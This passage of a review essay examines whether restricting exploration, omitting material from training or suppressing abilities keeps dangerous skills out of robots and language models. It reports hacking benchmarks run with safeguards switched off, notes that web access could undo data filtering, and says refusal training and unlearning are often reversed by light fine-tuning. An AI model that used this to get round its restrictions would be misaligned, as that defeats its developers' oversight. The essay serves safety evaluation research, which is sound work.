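The labels did not cause all of the gaps. COLLIE's ants did not explore the safe ground directly behind the holes, and neither did ants with perfect, hand-written guidance. COLLIE builds on METRA's reward, so an ant that has gone round a hole gets the most reward by continuing in the direction of its code, and it never turns in behind the hole. Increasing the code from two dimensions to four made no difference. A forbidden area can therefore leave permitted ground behind it unexplored, and evaluators who assume that the agent knows the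 whole approved region will be wrong there too.

### Behaviour that nobody has a name for

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask people to label clips of an agent's behaviour. A clip of a football robot might be labelled "running", "kicking the ball" or "irrelevant". Their method, SRSD, trains a network to predict these labels, gives each labelled kind of behaviour an equal share of the codes, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the right kind. Like the other methods, it begins with unrestricted exploration.

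Labels work better than comparisons when there are many kinds of behaviour to learn. Suppose half of the agent's clips are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over 16 useful kinds. Labelling one clip has a 50% chance of providing information about a useful kind. A comparison helps with one chosen kind only if the first clip shows it and the second does not, which happens about 3% of the time. In a circular room with several target sectors, the skills HaSD learned from comparisons began to miss whole sectors once there were four, while those SRSD learned from labels covered up to 16 evenly. Comparisons can therefore leave gaps in behaviour that people want, which is a separate problem from the agent doing things they would forbid.

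The label "irrelevant" is a problem for safety testing because it covers painting, sleeping, falling over and attacking a spectator, and the network doesn't learn to distinguish between them. SRSD also discards the clips it predicts to be irrelevant before anyone sees them. This saves a great deal of time. Only 2% of the clips in a random sample from the one-legged hopper showed anything relevant, while with sorting, more than half of the labels went to relevant behaviour in every environment. But people then rarely see the behaviour most likely to surprise them, and if the network misclassifies a clip as irrelevant, nobody gets the chance to correct it.

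Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that SRSD learns only skills that are meaningful to people, a limitation they consider desirable if the aim is aligned behaviour. That is reasonable for a developer, but for an evaluator it would help to keep the discarded clips and have someone review a sample of them.

### When the preference model is wrong

The errors so far come from missing judgements, but a preference model can also learn the wrong features from the judgements it has. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) tested DoDont, a method that trains a classifier on videos of what an agent should and should not do. The classifier reached more than 97% accuracy on its eight training videos of a simulated cheetah, some of which showed it flipping over. But the floor changed colour from place to place, and the classifier based its scores on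 the floor instead of the cheetah. It gave high scores to flips it had not seen before, and the trained cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. DoDont's developers had avoided this by using a plain floor for the classifier, so the failure reflects the test conditions more than the method. However, a kitchen also has many coloured surfaces, and the high accuracy on the training videos did not reveal the problem.

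Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, uses a large pretrained model as the judge. For a task with images, the model compares each picture with two descriptions, such as "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally", and the agent earns its usual reward only if the second fits better. FoG's cheetah flipped less than any other that learned to travel widely. The researchers then made the judge worse by reversing some of its verdicts at random. The cheetah flipped more often as they reversed more verdicts, but its coverage stayed at 29 squares and fell only to 26.7 when they reversed half. A developer who watched only coverage would hardly have noticed that the judge had stopped working.

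Cutting the reward for unwanted behaviour more sharply did not always make the agent safer. When FoG gave a four-legged robot no reward in states that looked like flips, the robot mostly stayed near its starting point and still flipped in some episodes. When FoG gave a tenth of the usual reward in those states, the robot explored much more widely and stopped flipping. FoG also failed to teach a cheetah agent two restrictions at once. The agent was supposed to avoid both flipping and the right-hand side of the track, but it learned only to avoid flipping.

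COLLIE's weight has a different weakness. It depends only on the differences between a state's distances from the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, so a state at distances of 1, 2 and 3 gets the same weight, 0.42, as one at 51, 52 and 53. COLLIE considers unfamiliarity when it chooses what to ask people, but the weight that guides the agent does not indicate when a judgement is a guess. COLLIE has a mathematical guarantee that its error rate stays below about twice the lowest possible rate, but this holds only as the number of labels grows without limit, and the experiments used 40.

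Simulated labels only approximate human preferences. When Hussonnois and colleagues labelled 400 clips themselves for SRSD, they disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time. They often accepted paths that ended just outside the target, which the formula used for the simulated labels rejected. SRSD still learned similar skills. Such disagreements matter more when the approved region borders a hazard.

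### What the papers test outside the approved region

None of the papers on CDP, HaSD, COLLIE, SRSD and FoG tests whether the finished agent has a dangerous skill outside the approved region, or how quickly it could learn one. They measure how widely the skills range, how often the skills enter forbidden areas or break a rule, and how useful the skills are for later tasks. Those later tasks were designed to avoid danger. HaSD's controller never had a goal inside a hazard, and COLLIE's ant lost 20 points for each step in an unsafe area.

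The closest evidence comes from experiments with other aims. HaSD's remaining hazard cost shows that a controller can use its skills to enter hazards, and α-HaSD at 0 shows that the unrestricted skills remain available. In both cases the agent is a point that can move in any direction, so it needs no special ability to enter a hazard. Flipping over, or striking someone with a knife, takes coordination that an agent may never have practised. FoG's cheetah learned to run with very few flips, but Yang and colleagues did not try to make it flip or measure how much training that would take.

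## What exploration under safety constraints never reaches

HaSD penalises a robot for entering a hazard, but the robot can still score higher overall by entering one. Methods for *safe exploration* set firmer limits. While learning, the agent may try only what it has good evidence is safe. These limits also determine which behaviour the agent never tries.

### Going only where return is possible

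Most exploration methods assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore allow only safe policies, which they define as those under which an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its starting state with probability at least δ, given its current beliefs about its surroundings.

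Determining whether a safe policy exists can take an impractical amount of computation, so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check but also rules out some moves that are safe enough. In one small grid world, the agent can step down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. Moving east would reveal a lot of new ground, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The true chance of return is 0.8, and the algorithm overestimates the risk by a factor of two. When δ, the required chance of return, is set to 1, the agent never goes east.

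They also simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps, and measured what it learned by how far the entropy of its height map fell:

| Required chance of return, δ | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety limits can therefore increase coverage, although among the restricted rovers, those with looser limits learned more. With δ at 1, safe exploration was impossible. The benefit of safety limits depends largely on whether a mistake ends the exploration. In a simulator that returns the agent to the start after each failure, getting stuck in a crater ends only the current episode, so unrestricted exploration has a large advantage that it would not have on Mars.

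Defining safety as the ability to return is also narrow. The kitchen robot could cut someone and then roll back to its starting place. The cut would be safe under this definition unless the robot's state included the person's condition.

### Growing a safe set from a starting point

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, consider a simpler problem in which one trial doesn't affect the outcome of another. Their method, SafeOpt, chooses a setting x, tries it and gets a noisy measurement of f(x). The value of f(x) must never fall below a threshold h. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern could be painful.

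SafeOpt needs at least one setting that people already know is safe, called the seed. It also needs a number L, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast f can change: two settings a distance d apart can differ in f by at most L·d. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to give a lower bound l(x) on f(x). SafeOpt then certifies a new setting x′ as safe if some certified setting x satisfies

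l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose h = 0, L = 2 and l(x) = 1. At a distance d from x, f is at least 1 − 2d, so it cannot fall below zero while d is at most 0.5. SafeOpt therefore certifies every setting within 0.5 of x. It then tries settings that might enlarge the certified set or be the best.

Let x be the speed of a two-legged robot, in metres per second, and let f measure how far it stays from falling. The robot walks steadily at speeds up to 2, falls at speeds between 2 and 3, and runs steadily from 3 to 5. Its engineers know that a speed of 1 is safe. Between 1 and 2, f drops in a straight line from 1 to 0. If measurements are perfect, SafeOpt first certifies speeds up to 1.5. At 1.5, f is 0.5, so SafeOpt extends the limit to 1.75. At 1.75, f is 0.25, and the limit moves to 1.875. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, so the limit never reaches 2. If the measurements are accurate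 only to within 0.1, the limit stops at 1.9.

SafeOpt can't skip over the unsafe speeds either. If a certified walking speed were enough to certify a speed of 3, the same inequality would certify every speed in between, because each is closer to the walking speed. That includes 2.5, at which the robot falls. SafeOpt can't certify an unsafe speed if L is correct and the lower bounds hold, so the robot never learns that it can run, however many trials it makes.

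Running may be safe for the robot but dangerous for a bystander. Evaluators who looked only at the speeds SafeOpt had tried would report that the robot walks. But anyone who could set the speed to 4 could make it run without further training.

### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and SafeOpt finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. They do not guarantee the best setting overall, because no algorithm with the same information could certify anything outside the reachable set. Later work keeps this limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) can certify settings from the statistical model alone, without L, but its target is still the best setting within the largest safe set reachable from the seed. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016)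 combines SafeOpt's growing set with the requirement that the agent can return. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) guarantees that exploration covers, to within a tolerance, the states the agent can safely reach and return from.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. SafeOpt assumes that L is known, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains. If the robot's engineers wrongly set L to 0.5, SafeOpt would certify every speed up to 3 as safe after the first measurement, and the robot would fall. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that it is unclear how to obtain a related limit on the smoothness of f, and proposes estimating it from data.

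Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee gives no information about what the robot could do outside the certified set. The robot has never tried speeds of 2.5 or 4, so its records don't show that it falls at one and runs at the other.

### Reaching a safe region across a gap

SafeOpt assumes that a trial can't be interrupted. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. The method first runs SafeOpt, then learns which states it can recover from and which settings achieve the recovery. After that, it tries uncertified settings from anywhere in the range. If the robot nears the edge of the states it knows how to recover from, a backup policy takes over.

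GoSafe was tested on a real pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 spent learning to recover, GoSafe began to search more widely. It cut most of the trials in this wider search short, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. A method that only discouraged failures found a similarly good controller much sooner, but it did fail. In one run it took 28 trials and failed 10 times, and in another it took 18 trials and failed 7 times.

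GoSafe can still miss safe abilities. Baumann and colleagues note that a trial might have ended well if the backup policy had not stopped it, and GoSafe tries it again only if the set of known recoverable states grows enough. Their guarantee of finding the best policy holds only if that policy keeps the robot inside the region where it can learn to recover. If our two-legged robot must lean further forward to run than it did while walking, the backup policy may interrupt every attempt. An evaluator should therefore record an interrupted trial as unknown, not as a failure.

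GoSafe also has to divide the possible states into a grid, which is impractical for most robots. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by using the paths of earlier safe trials. If a policy took the robot safely through some state, the same policy can serve as a backup whenever the robot returns to that state. This made a global search possible on a real robot arm with seven joints.

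GoSafeOpt needs frequent measurements of the robot's state and a known limit on how far the robot can move between them. If a blade moves at 2 metres per second and the robot checks its position 50 times a second, the blade can travel 4 centimetres between checks, so the backup policy has to act at least 4 centimetres before the safety limit. GoSafeOpt's guarantee covers only constraints on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, and not harm that builds up over time.

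### Learning many skills under a constraint

SafeOpt and its successors look for one good policy, whereas skill discovery needs many. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, add a *safety critic* to the distance reward of LSD. The critic is a network that estimates the risk that the robot's current behaviour will lead to an unsafe state, giving less weight to failures further in the future. Their method, SASD, trains the skills to maximise

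Q_skill − λ(Q_safe − ε)

where Q_skill is the expected skill reward, Q_safe is the critic's estimate of risk and ε is the highest risk that the developer allows. Training raises λ while the estimated risk is above ε. In HaSD, by contrast, the weight of the penalty stays the same however often the robot enters hazards.

Kim and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to handle a box in 16,000 simulated environments at once. They counted five things as unsafe: joints close to their limits, joints moving too fast, hands moving faster than 2 metres per second, contact forces of 100 newtons or more on the robot, and a box outside the robot's reach. Skills were safer when ε was lower. The skill reward showed no clear relationship with safety, but Kim and colleagues don't expect this to hold for other robots and constraints.

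Unlike HaSD, SASD prepares its skills for a controller that switches between them. During training, it runs random sequences of three skills, so the critic also learns about the transitions. How often the robot switched skills had almost no effect on the share of episodes without a violation. That share fell gradually in episodes longer than those in training, but stayed above 90%. On later tasks, a controller learned faster with SASD's skills than with unrestricted ones, probably because it had fewer options to search.

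Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, compared several methods on a simulated arm with a small cube on a table. They measured coverage by dividing the space around the cube into 125 boxes and counting how many the cube entered. The arm hardly touched the cube with DIAYN and often knocked it off the table with LSD. With SASD, the arm pushed the cube safely but never learned to lift it. Their method, SLIM, was as safe as SASD and had much higher coverage, because the arm learned to grasp the cube and lift it in many directions.

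In this experiment, the way the agent explored mattered more than the safety limit in whether it learned to lift. SASD didn't learn to lift under its safety constraint, but neither did LSD, which has no such constraint. SLIM learned to lift despite a penalty for unsafe states. It adds a reward for reaching towards the cube and trains a separate critic for each of its three rewards. When Emukpere and colleagues removed the safety reward, the arm still moved the cube in many directions but stretched into unsafe positions. If an evaluator finds that a restricted agent lacks an ability, the restriction may not be the reason, and a better exploration method might produce the ability without breaking any safety rule.

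URSA, the method that Grillotti and colleagues used on a real four-legged robot, has an explicit constraint. A designer writes a cost c(s) that is zero or less when a state is safe, for instance when the robot is upright, and positive when it is not. The constraint is

C(s, z) ≤ 0

where C is the expected total of future costs under skill z, with later costs counting less. When a skill breaks the constraint, training puts safety ahead of everything else. The robot learned from five hours of walking. As we saw, its skills covered four times as much as those of the alternatives, but those methods were also looking for less variety, so the comparison doesn't tell us how much coverage the constraint cost.

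A limit on total cost can let a robot offset unsafe moments with safe ones. If five upright steps cost −1 each and a fall costs 4, the total is −1, ignoring the discount for later steps, and the skill passes. A designer can avoid this by giving every safe state a cost of zero.

URSA also keeps a list of up to 4,096 varied behaviours, adds only behaviours from safe states, and chooses new skills close to those on the list. Grillotti and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exploration to skills like those the robot has already encountered. However, URSA uses every step, safe or not, to train a model that predicts what will happen next. If the robot falls during training, the fall is left off the list but still affects the model's weights. An evaluator would want to know whether this makes an unsafe skill quicker to learn later.

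### What a safety policy costs

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) directly measured what an agent loses when it is restricted. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, starting it from many states. They then froze it and trained a second policy to reach goals, with the safety policy taking over whenever the risk was too high.

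One task was to move a cart along a track while balancing a pole on it. An agent without the safety policy reached about 98% of its goals, and the restricted agent reached about 70%. The difference arose partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from the ends of the track, and some goals were close to the ends. Every goal was on the permitted part of the track, so the restricted agent missed some goals that it was allowed to reach. An evaluator who tested only the restricted agent would have underestimated what the cart could do. With a simulated drone, the restricted agent did almost as well as the unrestricted one, though its results varied more.

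The loss of coverage depended on when the safety policy took over and when it handed back control. In the main cart experiment, it took over when it might need more than about 70 steps to return the cart to a stable state, and handed back control when that estimate fell below 30. When the researchers set both limits to 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes. Under the main settings, some runs had no mistakes, but the worst cart run had 27 and the worst drone run had 7.

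### A safety critic needs examples of failure

All of the cart's mistakes in the main experiment happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means it took over too late. In a typical case, the critics' risk estimates differed widely just before the mistake. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety policy had rarely trained in those states.

SASD's critic shows why such training matters. Let I(s) be 1 if a state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For an unsafe state, the critic learns to output 1. For a safe state, it learns to output

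γ Q_safe(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a failure always follows three steps later, the correct output is 0.9³, or about 0.73. But if the training data contain no failures, a critic that outputs zero everywhere fits them perfectly. It would give the same zero to a robot slicing a carrot and to one swinging a knife at someone.

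*Learning to be Safe* (2020), which introduced the critic that SASD uses, accepts that an agent must visit unsafe states to learn to be safe. It suggests getting examples of these states from simulation, from slow movements or sessions with a person present, or from records of past accidents. A robot with a perfect safety record in the real world may therefore have failed many times in a simulator. Those failures show an evaluator some of what the robot can do outside its safe set.

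Safety constraints cover only the kinds of failure that the developers chose to count. SASD's list of unsafe states was written for a robot handling a box and does not mention people. If a kitchen robot used the same list, its critic could rate slowly pressing a blade against someone's arm as low risk, as long as the force stayed below 100 newtons.

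## Whether an ability left out of training stays out

The kitchen robot could bring a knife to a person by combining two harmless skills, though nobody had trained it to. Language models can similarly develop abilities that nobody trained them to have. Some developers have left material on hacking or weapons out of training to keep the related abilities from developing, and results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well this works.

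Developers can leave a subject out of training at two stages. They can filter the pretraining text so that the model reads little or nothing about the subject, or they can leave the subject out of the later training on tasks. The second restriction is much weaker, because the model may still have read a lot about the subject in pretraining.

### Hacking skill without hacking tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, so any hacking skill it has probably comes from general improvements. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the model's relative weakness at building attacks as an intended result of this choice.

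Anthropic tested Opus 5 alongside Claude Opus 4.8, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model not open to the general public. The tests cover two steps of an attack. An attacker must first find a flaw, a mistake that makes a program crash or misbehave. The attacker then needs an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow, such as reading a secret file.

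The first test, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty version and the correction, and has to build an exploit. The test records progress at 16 checkpoints. In the second test, OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, and has to find a flaw and exploit it without any clues about where the flaws are. In the third, it starts from known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has 250 attempts to turn them into exploits that copy a secret. Anthropic switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests.

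| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, attempts with any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least some progress in 218 attempts and produced a working exploit in 131 of them (60%). Mythos 5 did so in 221 of the 225 attempts where it made some progress (98%), and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172 (13%).

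A model can become good at hacking without hacking tasks in its training, so evaluators can't assume that a model is unable to hack because it wasn't trained on such tasks. Opus 5 completed 99 exploits on ExploitBench without any deliberate training for it, while the model from eight weeks earlier had completed two.

The remaining gap in exploits could mean that leaving out the training limited the ability. Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, so a gap in one skill suggests that the model lacked practice in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this weakness partly to the training that Anthropic avoided.

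But a small difference in reliability could produce the same gap. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 60% of its exploits, and one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time will finish 98%. Those completion rates match the Firefox test. Mythos 5 might just make slightly fewer mistakes than Opus 5 on any long and delicate task. The gap also varies between tests. In ExploitGym, where models try to exploit 869 known flaws, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw.

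### Attacks on whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach a goal, such as stealing data, by combining several weaknesses on different machines, including outdated software, wrong settings and reused passwords.

Opus 5 completed the first network, a simulated company, in 8 of 10 attempts. The second was similar but had some basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on it, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. It did not complete the third, an industrial control system, but on average it got further than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once they are inside. Real networks may be harder to attack,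 because the simulated ones had no people defending them.

These attacks depend heavily on exploring, keeping track of what has worked, and trying something else after a failure. An agent can learn all of this from ordinary software work, which may be why Opus 5 kept up with Mythos 5 here but not in the exploit tests. The results on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks from the company Irregular, don't fit this explanation. It also tests planning over many stages, yet Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its challenges while Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. Opus 4.8 solved 24.4%.

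Opus 5 did not look like a weak hacker in a later comparison with other companies' models. In November 2026 it came first on BB Arena, a test in which agents attack web applications without seeing their source code, with 22 of 100 challenges solved. This is weaker evidence than the institute's tests, because Mythos 5 was not included and BB Arena also sells training material for AI security.

### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

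A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, once with hacking tasks and once without, and change nothing else. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways too. Anthropic's statement about training covers only Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much hacking practice the other two had. If Mythos 5 had none either, leaving hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training explains none of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

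Avoiding hacking tasks also does not remove text about hacking from the training data. Opus 5 learned partly from the public internet, where security researchers publish a lot. Anthropic describes several ways it cleans and filters its data, such as removing duplicates, but does not mention removing security material.

Ordinary programming practice also trains much of the same skill. A model that learns to repair faulty code has to learn to find the faults. Anthropic lets all users ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, because this is a normal part of writing secure software. It would be hard to leave this ability out without making the model a worse programmer.

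Anthropic says that it did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5 for cyber abilities, and that their cyber skills probably come from their general ones. Yet Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, while Sonnet 5 produced none and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. We can therefore infer little from the omission alone about how well such a model can hack, and its general capability is a more useful predictor.

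The gap with the Mythos models did not last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, reported that this newer model was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost every cyber test. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later and, according to its *System Card* (2026), matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported.

Whether general progress made up for the missing practice depends on how Anthropic trained Opus 5.5. According to the executive summary for Opus 5, the company did not specifically train that model for cyber tasks. The cyber paragraph in the summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. If Anthropic left those tasks out again, the omission delayed the ability by about two months, but if it included them, Opus 5.5 is not evidence about the effect of omission.

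### Reducing a skill during training

Anthropic had tried a more active restriction earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the company experimented with reducing certain cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, aiming to weaken them more than others.

There is weak evidence that this worked. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. But on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 52.4% to Opus 4.7's 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic had held back the model's hacking but not its programming. However, the institute considered a gap of 2.8 points between two other models to be within the margin of error, so a gap of 3.8 points is weak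 evidence. Two companies' models could also differ in this way for many other reasons.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7, so any reduction in Opus 4.7's cyber ability did not fully carry over. A developer who wants to hold an ability back has to do so in each new model, despite any general improvement in that model.

### The same model with and without the material

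The closest thing to a clean experiment comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its weights, run it without the company's safeguards and train it further. Moonshot said it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for this reason. It also trained a version with that material included and used an in-house test to measure how well each version could exploit real software flaws.

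Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the earlier model, Kimi K3.

The effect of the cuts looks larger or smaller depending on the comparison. The released version failed 19% of tasks, twice the full version's 9.5%. The test may also understate the effect, because the full version already solves nine tasks in ten and harder tasks might separate the two more. On the other hand, the full version gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3 and the released version still gained 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained without the material that Moonshot removed. The released version was also only a few points behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

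Kimi K3 is a less useful comparison than the version without the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantial further training by reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, so the rise from 33.3% to 81% reflects all of that training. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share the same base. The cuts could affect only what Moonshot added, because K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's result therefore shows what happens when a developer leaves a subject out late in training, not what a model would be like if it had never read about the subject.

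We also can't tell from these figures where the 47.7 points came from. They may come from general practice at programming and long tasks, as Anthropic believes happened with Opus 5. But "material about cyberattacks" is a loose category. A developer could remove instructions for attacks but keep exercises in finding and repairing flaws, which would teach a model much of what it needs to carry out attacks.

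Kimi K3 itself may be a case where an ability was left out of training by accident. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that when government agencies tested K3 on ExploitBench, it did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The best comparison models produced complete exploits for about 20. Yet K3 completed a simulated attack on a network. Like Opus 5, it was better at linking known weaknesses than at building difficult exploits, although its exploit skills were far weaker than Opus 5's.

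One explanation for K3's weak exploit results is that it learned from another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, the generally available version of the Mythos model. Fable's safeguards block many cyber requests, so those outputs would contain few exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the weak results as consistent with the accusation. If the accusation is true, K3 copied Fable's general skill but missed the exploit skill that the safeguards withheld. But this explanation depends on an accusation, and K3 may just have been a less capable model.

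### Filtering the text a model learns from

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from pretraining data, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, whereas safety methods applied after pretraining had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

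We would expect this if the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed. In the terms used for the kitchen robot, it was absent and hard to acquire, at least up to the amount of training the researchers tried. Filtering is therefore especially attractive for open-weight models, since their developers can't stop anyone from training them further.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, as a search tool would. The filter had removed facts about biological threats, but the models could still read a passage and reason about it. A language-model agent with a web browser may be able to find the same passage by itself. Connecting the browser would then be enough to lift the restriction, and an attacker would need no training examples or access to the weights. Filtering gives the most protection when the information is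 also hard to find elsewhere.

Leaving a subject out of training may work less well for larger models. The models in this experiment had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. A large model that has learned advanced chemistry from ordinary textbooks will understand a good deal about explosives even if it has never read about bombs. The experiment doesn't show how much a model of that size could work out about a missing subject from related ones.

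### Facts and skills

These cases suggest that leaving something out of training works better for withholding specific knowledge than for withholding general skills that an agent can combine in new ways. This is an inference, because none of the studies compared the two directly.

The difference may arise because a model can learn some skills by trial and error. If it has never read a chemical's boiling point, being good at programming won't help it recall the number, so it has to read it somewhere or measure it. But a model that has never built an exploit can still read the faulty program, run it and change its approach, seeing within seconds whether each change worked. On ExploitBench, a model could take up to 300 turns in a single attempt, which gave it many chances to make up for what it had not learned in training.

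Building exploits seems to require both knowing particular tricks for getting around a browser's defences and being patient and careful over many steps. This would explain why Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but lagged at building exploits, and why Moonshot's cuts lowered the score without coming close to removing the skill.

The evidence for this division is weaker than it may look, because the biology experiment differs from the hacking cases in almost every respect. O'Brien and colleagues used small models, filtered their text from the beginning and measured knowledge, whereas Anthropic and Moonshot used much larger models, left material out later and measured success at tasks. Any of these differences could explain why omission worked better in biology. A better test would remove security texts from a large model's pretraining data, then test how well the model answers questions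 about known exploits and how well it builds exploits. If the inference is right, the model should do much worse on the questions than its general ability would predict, but only somewhat worse at building exploits.

The difference matters for premise 2 of the critic's argument, that what an agent would have learned in a forbidden region does not appear in its repertoire. It is reasonable to assume that an agent never acquired rare facts if developers left them out early enough and the agent can't look them up, but this is a poor assumption about one use of a skill that the agent practises everywhere else. For example, training that makes a model excellent at programming also tends to make it good at finding flaws, even if the developer wants only the first ability.

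## Whether a suppressed ability can be recovered, and what recovery proves

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model usually trains the model further, because leaving the ability out would mean starting training again. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. Unlearning aims to remove an ability or body of knowledge, for example by training the model to give correct answers a lower probability. In most experiments, both methods change the model's behaviour much more than its underlying abilities, and asking a different kind of question or fine-tuning the model a little brings much of the ability back.

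Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely. They would keep it for training that leaves a model roughly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data in question. In their view, refusing, lowering the probability of certain answers and scrambling a model's internal activity are different aims, and a low test score doesn't show that a method achieved unlearning in the stricter sense. A model that never saw some text may still work out a few answers about it, whereas a model trained to refuse scores zero, so its lower score is a sign of more suppression rather than deeper removal.

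### Why behaviour changes before the ability does

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them seem changed. The abilities returned after a few steps of training on a task that needed them.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how long an ability outlasts the behaviour. It uses an invented language whose sentences follow four levels of grammar rules. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions at every level. The researchers trained a small model on the whole language, then deleted half of the expansions and continued training on sentences that used only the rest. Nothing in this second stage penalised the deleted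 expansions.

The share of deleted rules in the model's own sentences soon fell from half to almost zero. But when the researchers gave it text that used those rules, it still interpreted them correctly and predicted what came next. It lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

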